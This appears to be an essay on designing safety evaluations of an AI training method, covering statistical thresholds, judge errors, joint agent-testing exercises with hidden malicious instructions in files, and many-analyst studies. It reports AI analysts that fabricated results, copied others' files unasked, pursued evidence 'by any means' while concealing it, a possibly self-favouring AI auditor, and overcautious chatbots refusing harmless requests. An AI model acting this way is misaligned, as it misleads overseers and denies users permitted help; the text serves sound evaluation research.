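A strict rule can also affect what researchers study. A team working on a familiar problem with good judges may need 190 prompts per model, while a team studying a new kind of deception may need 1,090 to detect an equally large effect if its judges have a J of only 0.3. With the same budget, the first team will get more methods accepted. Researchers who need results will tend to choose well-measured problems and small changes to established methods, even if the neglected problems are more dangerous.

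Overly conservative criteria also favor blunt methods. A chatbot that refuses everything will easily pass a test that requires every analysis to find a reduction in harmful compliance. A more selective method that keeps the chatbot useful may fail because its effect is smaller. The lab can limit this problem by also testing for unnecessary refusals, but each added requirement further lowers the joint power unless the lab collects more data.

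### The case for strictness

A company doing the cost calculation has to choose several numbers, and it may choose them to suit itself. In the lab's table, switching to the opposite view of the costs changes the required reduction from 1 point to 9. A company that wants to adopt its own method can claim that rejecting it would have a very high cost and that it probably works. A fixed standard is crude, but the company can't lower it by changing its assumptions. The risk of self-serving assumptions is a strong reason for someone other than the company to set the costs and the prior probabilities.

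Assuming even odds may also be too generous. If only one candidate method in ten works and both mistakes are equally bad, the required reduction rises from 5 points to about 10.5, which is stricter than the usual 2.5% standard. Low odds are realistic when the candidate comes from a large search, like the automated researchers' search described earlier.

A training method that does nothing can still lead to harm if a lab believes it works and relaxes other safeguards. Suppose the original model gives harmful answers to 40% of harmful requests and a filter catches 80% of those answers, so users receive harmful answers to 8% of the requests. The lab believes its training has halved the 40% to 20%, so it loosens the filter, which annoys customers, until it catches only 60% of harmful answers. The lab expects the rate of harmful answers reaching users to stay at 8% (20% × 40%), but if the training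 did nothing, the rate doubles to 16% (40% × 40%).

Some mistakes also last longer than others. A lab that wrongly rejects a method can test it again next month with better judges, losing a month's use of it. Strictness makes more sense before a permanent action, such as publishing a model's weights, provided that waiting does little harm. Delaying a safeguard, however, can allow people to be harmed in ways that can't be undone.

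These are good reasons to demand strong evidence, but requiring judges to be unanimous is often an inefficient way to get it. With the better judge in the earlier example, about 370 prompts per model would be enough to cut the false-positive rate to 0.1% while keeping 80% power. The weak judge needs about three times as many prompts to reach the same power at the ordinary 2.5% rate.

A stricter threshold protects only against chance, though, and the better judge might still be biased in favour of the new model. Leamer illustrates the problem with volunteers who measure the width of a coin with rulers. Once their average is precise, the researcher should find a micrometer rather than recruit three more rooms of volunteers. Leamer also recommends combining different kinds of evidence, whose biases are unrelated. Instead of paying for several more model judges, the lab could spend the money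 on human labels for both models, or on a small trial with real users and the old filter still in place.

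## Running a many-analyst study of a safety intervention

To learn how much its result depends on its own choices, the lab would need outsiders to repeat the whole test, including generating and judging the outputs. Analysts who receive only the finished labels can't vary the choices that tend to matter most. The nearest precedents are two exercises in which government institutes jointly tested AI agents (models that use tools such as email, databases and web browsers).

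### The 2025 joint exercise on agents

The international network that ran the 2024 pilot held a larger exercise with nine participants and published the results in July 2025, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). Half of the exercise covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Singapore's institute ran two models, one large and closed and the other smaller and open, on 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks asked for something harmful, such as a fake passport. Others were harmless, but a file contained a hidden malicious instruction, or the agent could easily send private data to the wrong person. The other institutes translated the tasks and labelled the transcripts in their own languages. Two other models also judged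 the transcripts.

According to the human labels, the larger model passed 46% of the tasks on average, with a range of 33% to 57% across languages. The smaller model passed 23% on average, with a range of 14% to 35%. The overall pass rate was slightly higher in English, at about 40%, but only the larger model did better in English.

Agents could fail a task without doing anything unsafe. Refusing a harmless request counted as a failure, and the agents often couldn't complete harmless tasks (about 30% of them in English). Each rate also has a margin of error of up to 8 points because Singapore ran each task only once. Translation errors sometimes broke the tools as well.

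Depending on the language, one model judge disagreed with the human labels on 15% to 36% of tasks, and the other on 23% to 41%. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* gives averages of about 23% and 28%. Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili generally had the highest rates. The judges were usually more lenient than people. For example, when an agent started on a harmful task and then paused to ask a question, people marked it as a failure, but some judges passed it. In Mandarin Chinese, however, both judges were stricter than the human annotators. Comparing the languages using a model judge alone would therefore have mixed up the agents' behaviour with the judge's errors.

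In the other half of the exercise, the UK, Australia and the EU's AI Office tested two open models on hacking tasks under different settings. One model became less accurate as its output became more random, while the other hardly changed. Doubling the maximum attempt length produced almost no extra successes. The agents ran into bugs in the test environment on 13% to 40% of the tasks they failed.

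The institutes in this exercise mostly divided the work. Singapore produced all the main transcripts on fraud and leaks with one set-up, so we can't tell from them how much another institute's set-up would have changed the pass rates. France and Korea tried other models, settings and judge instructions, but only one institute tried each variation. The exercise also compared models and languages, not a system with and without a safety intervention.

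### The 2026 evaluation of data leaks

The Singapore and Korean institutes came closer to independent replication in 2026. In *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Baek, Noh and colleagues gave three models 12 routine office and personal tasks, six designed by each institute. In one task, the agent had to send a meeting summary to an outside company, using notes that included a private remark about suing that company. Each institute built its own test software and ran every model ten times on every task.

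The institutes' scores differed, but a claim about an intervention depends on the difference between two systems, so the gap between two of the models is a better guide. Model B was safer than Model A in both sets of results. The table shows Model B's lead in the share of runs that met every safety criterion, and in the share that did so and also completed the task correctly.

| Tasks | Measure | B's lead, Singapore's software | B's lead, Korea's software |
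|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's | Fully safe | 48.3 points | 41.7 points |
| Singapore's | Fully safe and correct | 41.7 points | 20.0 points |
| Korea's | Fully safe | 13.6 points | 12.9 points |
| Korea's | Fully safe and correct | 14.9 points | 11.7 points |

Model B's lead in safety was similar in both institutes' software. On Singapore's tasks, its lead on the combined measure was half as large in Korea's software as in Singapore's, because it completed only 35% of runs correctly in Korea's, compared with 58% in Singapore's. If Model B had been a retrained version of Model A, both institutes would have agreed that the training made it safer but not on how often it was both safe and useful.

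Some of that agreement may have arisen because the institutes used the same scoring criteria and the same judge model, which also played the user. An error in how that model scored the transcripts would have affected both sets of results. Two teams are also too few to measure the spread between teams, and again neither tested an intervention.

An agent that gives up early can look safe because it never reaches the step where it might leak something. Baek and colleagues therefore left out any safety criterion that a run never reached and reported how often this happened, a practice worth copying. For Model C on Korea's tasks, it happened 2.5% of the time in Singapore's software and 19.1% in Korea's, so the model's safety scores from the two institutes are based on rather different evidence.

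### AI agents as analysts

In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) tested whether AI agents could replace the volunteers in a many-analysts project. They used the red-card data, survey data on Americans' TV news habits and political views, and data from METR's trial of whether AI assistance changes how long programming tasks take. Each agent received a hypothesis and a fixed estimand, chose its own method and wrote a report. Four models worked under five sets of instructions, for 4,946 runs in total. Another model audited every run and passed 3,303.

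The agents disagreed even though they all had the same estimand. In the TV news data, runs that passed the audit differed on the direction of the effect.

The agents' conclusions depended heavily on their instructions. The most sceptical version told the agent that the hypothesis was probably false. The most extreme version told it to maximise the evidence for the hypothesis by any means and not to mention this in its report. The share of runs that supported the hypothesis was higher under the extreme version than under the sceptical one, by 34 percentage points for the TV news data and 66 for METR's trial. Telling an agent that the hypothesis was likely to be true had a modest effect, so the main danger is a user who asks for a favourable result.

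The audit rejected 57% of the runs with the most extreme instructions, compared with 23% of those with neutral ones, so 43% of the agents told to find support by any means still passed. The auditor was Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was also one of the four analysts. It rejected 18% of its own runs and between 26% and 48% of the other models' runs. Sonnet may have done better work, but without human checks we cannot rule out that the auditor favoured its own style. It also saw each run's results and conclusion, which could have influenced its judgement of the method.

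Gao and Xiao (2026, *When AI Analysts Disagree*) gave 150 agents ten years of trading data for an American share fund and asked each to estimate six trends, to find the source of the disagreement. A single choice often accounted for much of the spread. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars found that it grew by 6.1% a year, while agents that counted shares found that it fell by 4.6%. That choice explained 95% of the variance in the volume estimates. Both trends can be real, so the agents largely disagreed about which quantity to estimate. A more technical choice, whether to ignore the sign of a measure of market efficiency, also reversed the direction of a trend.

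After the agents reviewed one another's work, 42% of them changed a measure, but the spread of estimates hardly changed. They then saw the five top-rated reports. Estimates that used the same kind of measure moved much closer together, but mainly because agents copied. Of the agents that had measured volume in dollars, 87% switched to shares, while 68% of those that had counted shares switched to dollars. Agreement reached by copying adds no evidence. In early trials, agents that could access one another's files had copied from them without being asked.

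#### Shared blind spots

AI analysts also consider a narrower range of methods than people do. All 150 agents fitted a trend line to the data. In the human finance project that Gao and Xiao imitated, 58% of the teams instead used relative changes, which no agent tried. The wording of the instructions may partly explain this difference.

The range of estimates depends on which company made the model. In a further test with 35 agents running OpenAI models, 34 measured volume in shares, whereas only 60 of the 150 agents running Anthropic models did. The middle half of the volume estimates spanned 10.7 points among the Anthropic agents and 1.7 among the OpenAI agents. A researcher who had used only the OpenAI agents would have seen a near-consensus, because nearly all of them made the same choice. One agent measured volume in dollars and found growth of 5.8% a year, but the researcher could easily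 have dismissed it as an outlier.

Both studies used models that are no longer the strongest available, and newer models may explore more or less widely. Also, if the lab's analysts, its judges and the chatbot under test all come from one developer, they may have learned similar ideas of what a harmless answer looks like.

#### Cheap selective reporting

Gao and Xiao's experiment with the 150 agents cost $1,558 for three rounds, or about $3.50 per agent per round. By their account, the human project took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years. The low cost makes these projects possible for far more people, but also makes it easy to pick a favourable result. Suppose one in ten defensible analyses supports a company's claim. Twenty independent runs would cost about $70 and give the company an 88% chance of at least one favourable report. That report could be competent and fully reproducible,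 so readers would need to know about the other 19 runs to judge it properly.

### Screening specifications before estimating anything

Gao and Xiao concluded that running many agents wastes effort because most of them rediscover the same few choices. In the system they built, one agent lists the possible choices for a published paper. A second rates each option using the validity criteria of Simonsohn and colleagues and chooses the significance test. A third then runs the surviving specifications, and a fourth reviews the code.

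The agent rates each option before any of the alternative estimates exist, so it can't reject an option because of the result. This protection is incomplete because the published result is already known, and an agent might guess which options would cast doubt on it.

The researchers tried the system on ten papers from a management journal. It reproduced every original estimate, then produced 1,755 alternatives. For the papers' main results, the share of specifications that were statistically significant in the published direction ranged from 0% to 78%. Five papers contained an explicit claim of robustness that their own data did not support. The median cost was $56 per paper, for about three hours of computing.

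A second company's model repeated the whole process and reached the same overall verdict on six of the ten papers. Three of the four disagreements were about which significance test to use. For one of these papers, switching tests changed the share of supportive specifications from 0% to 38%. The fourth disagreement arose because the second model's specifications never controlled for an existing trend, and 46% of them were supportive, compared with 10% of the first model's. In the cases Gao and Xiao observed, leaving out an important choice made the paper look more robust than it was.

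A high share of supporting specifications can mislead even when the list of specifications is good. For one paper, 91 of 192 specifications supported the conclusion, but 90 of those also found an "effect" before the event that was supposed to cause it. The ten papers were not a random sample, and Gao and Xiao don't know how often their system raises false alarms. The system is an easy way to draft a list of specifications, preferably with models from several companies, but people still have to decide which specifications matter.

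### What the lab decides beforehand

The lab can combine these methods in one study. *Consensus-based guidance for conducting and reporting multi-analyst studies* (Aczel, Szaszi and colleagues, 2021) provides much of the procedure. A panel of about 50 experts, including organisers of earlier projects, supported its ten recommended practices. The guidance starts from an existing dataset, so the lab has to add the stages that produce one. The numbers in the rest of this section are invented.

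The lab first fixes the estimand. It might choose the reduction in the chance that a single answer gives harmful help, averaged over several reasonable chatbot setups. It states where the requests come from and writes down a definition of harm. It sets the smallest reduction that matters at 5 percentage points and limits any rise in unnecessary refusals. The people who write the definition should also settle borderline cases at this stage. In the 2025 exercise, annotators disagreed about, for example, whether an agent may send personal data to a doctor without removing the patient's name.

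Next, the lab registers a decision rule that uses the reduction, corrected for the judges' errors. The "combinations" in the rule are the 12 pairings of output team and judge described below.

| 95% interval for the overall reduction | Estimates from the 12 combinations | Action |
|---|---|---|
| Entirely above 5 points | All at least 5 points | Staged release to all users |
| Entirely above 5 points | At least one below 5 points | Limited release, and more human labels for the low combinations |
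| Includes 5 points | Any | Keep the old method and collect more data |
| Entirely below 5 points | Any | Keep the old method |

If unnecessary refusals rise beyond the limit, the lab keeps the old method regardless of the table. Under the table, the lab also waits when the evidence is inconclusive, because the training could backfire.

Aczel and colleagues distinguish this plan for the whole project from the plans of individual analysts. They recommend that organisers ask all the analysts to register a plan, or none. Organisers can instead disguise the data, as the lab does, so that analysts can't tell which choices favour which conclusion.

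### Separating outputs, judging and analysis

Three teams from outside the lab each send the same 1,000 new requests to both models, using their own templates, settings and code. This produces 6,000 outputs. A coordinator replaces the models' names with random codes and shuffles the outputs before anyone judges them.

Four judges then label all 6,000 outputs. The best-practice guide from NAAIMES advises using the same scoring criteria and graders for all the models in a comparison. The study follows that advice within each comparison because each judge labels both models' outputs, and using four judges shows how the results change with the judge. The three output teams and four judges give 12 sets of labels.

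Ten analysts each analyse all 12 sets, which gives 120 estimates. This lets the lab see whether the estimates vary mostly by output team, judge or analyst. If the lab gave each analyst a different team's outputs and a different judge's labels, it could not separate these effects.

#### Recruiting analysts and keeping them apart

According to the 2021 guidance, one additional analyst is often enough to check whether a conclusion is robust, but measuring how much analysts' estimates vary takes more. Even ten analysts give only a rough measurement. If their estimates have a standard deviation of 5 points, the true standard deviation could be anywhere from about 3.4 to 9.1 points, assuming the estimates are normally distributed.

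Aczel and colleagues suggest choosing analysts who differ in experience, discipline and allegiance to rival theories when the aim is to explore the range of reasonable choices. The lab could recruit five human teams, partly to suggest methods that no agent would try, and include one team that doubts the training works. The other analysts could be AI agents from five developers. Repeated runs of one model should count as one analyst. The lab should give all the agents the same neutral instructions and register the wording.

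The guidance recommends that analysts not discuss their work until all have submitted their first reports. If one analyst asks a question, the organisers should send the answer to everybody. The AI agents need separate computing environments with no access to one another's files. They should also have no web access, because some agents in Bertran and colleagues' early tests repeated published findings instead of analysing the data.

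After the first reports are in, analysts can review one another's methods, with names and results removed, and correct mistakes. The lab should use the first-round estimates, apart from clear errors, as its main result, because the agents so readily copied the top-rated reports. It can report later revisions separately.

### Human labels and the audit

People label a random sample of 400 outputs from each model. If the true rates are 40% and 20%, these labels alone would estimate the reduction to within about 6 percentage points. The lab can also use them to estimate each judge's error rates separately for the two models and to pool the judges' verdicts with the human labels.

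The labellers shouldn't know which model wrote an output or what the judges decided. In the 2025 exercise, the institutes kept the judges' verdicts off the main annotation sheet because participants in an earlier round had raised this concern. A second person should label some of the same outputs so the lab can measure how often people disagree.

Someone then has to check the analyses. Bertran and colleagues gave their auditor the full record of each run because some agents had invented their results, but an auditor who can see an estimate may be harder on analyses with unwelcome results. The lab can therefore split the check in two. A program reruns each analyst's code and checks that the reported numbers match. An auditor then reads the code and the reasons for each choice, with every estimate removed, and decides whether the analysis meets the registered criteria.

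The auditor should be independent of the lab, and an AI auditor should not be the same model as any of the analysts. The lab can test the auditor by including a few analyses with deliberate mistakes and counting how many the auditor finds. Code reviews in Gao and Xiao's system found five errors serious enough to invalidate results across ten papers. Reviewers should also read a sample of transcripts from each output team, before anyone learns which code belongs to which model, to look for problems such as answers cut off by a length limit.

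### Publishing the results and making the decision

Under the 2021 guidance, organisers should publish, no later than the report, the code, results and conclusions of every analysis that its author has not withdrawn. They can omit an analysis with major errors from the main results, but they should explain why and put its results in a supplement. With AI analysts, the lab should also publish a log of every run it started, including those that crashed or failed the audit. Otherwise it could run 50 agents and present only ten. Bertran and colleagues add that researchers should disclose the exact prompts, as they would code and data.

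A lab can't always publish everything from a safety study. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from the Canadian government, argues for giving readers enough information to understand and trust the results. UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) favours maximum transparency, with exceptions for material such as jailbreak details and datasets on biological or cyber weapons. The lab can publish all the labels, code and estimates, and let only vetted reviewers read the harmful outputs.

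Suppose the overall reduction is 15 points, with an interval from 9 to 21, and the 12 combinations give estimates from 8 to 20 points. Suppose also that unnecessary refusals stay within the limit. Then the first row of the table applies, and the lab begins a staged release.

Now suppose the overall result is still clearly above 5 points, but one output team, which used no system prompt, found a reduction of only about 2 points under all four judges. The second row applies, so the lab limits the release and pays for more human labels of that team's outputs. If the labels confirm the result, the training probably works only with a system prompt. The lab could then use the new model in its own chatbot, where it controls the prompt, but shouldn't promise the same protection to other companies that write their own prompts.

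The study tests only the requests on the list, so it can't show how well the model will resist attackers once they adapt to it. The lab has to monitor that during the staged release.

### What a small team can leave out

A small team may not be able to afford three output teams, four judges, ten analysts and 800 human labels. UK AISI reports that the French institute advises first working out which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision, then starting with light testing to see whether there is anything worth pursuing. The table shows what the lab would lose by using a cheaper version of each stage.

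| Full study | Cheaper version | What the lab loses |
|---|---|---|
| Ten analysts | One outside analyst | Any measure of the spread between analysts, and most of the chance of finding a dissenter |
| Three output teams | One team using two templates | Protection against a bug or setting that affects every output |
| Four judges | One judge, checked against human labels | Evidence about which outputs are hard to classify |
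| 400 human labels per model | 100 per model | Precision, as the margin grows from about 6 to 12 points |
| Outside auditor | AI auditor from another developer | Some independence, and human judgement about unusual methods |

Using fewer analysts is usually the best way to save money, because comparing two rates in an experiment involves fewer analytic choices than analysing survey data. But if a quarter of competent analysts would reach a different conclusion, one outside analyst has a 25% chance of revealing the disagreement, compared with about 94% for ten. An AI-generated list of specifications costs tens of dollars and can make up for some of what the missing analysts would have contributed.

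Dropping extra judges also does little harm as long as people label outputs from both models. Having only one team generate the outputs is riskier. On Singapore's tasks in the 2026 evaluation, changing the test software halved one model's lead on the combined measure, even though the judge stayed the same.

With only 100 labels per model, the lab could still confirm a large effect. A 20-point reduction would have an interval from about 8 to 32 points, entirely above the 5-point minimum. A 10-point reduction would have an interval from about −3 to 23 points, so the lab could not decide.

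Even the smallest team should keep the steps that take little work, such as registering the estimand and the decision rule, hiding the models' names, and publishing every result. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that members of the international network agree that evaluators should check the quality of their results, for example by reading transcripts, even when resources are limited. The human labels are the only expensive item that a small team can't drop entirely. Without them, the lab couldn't tell whether the training had reduced harmful answers or only changed how the judges read them, no matter how many judges and analysts it recruited.
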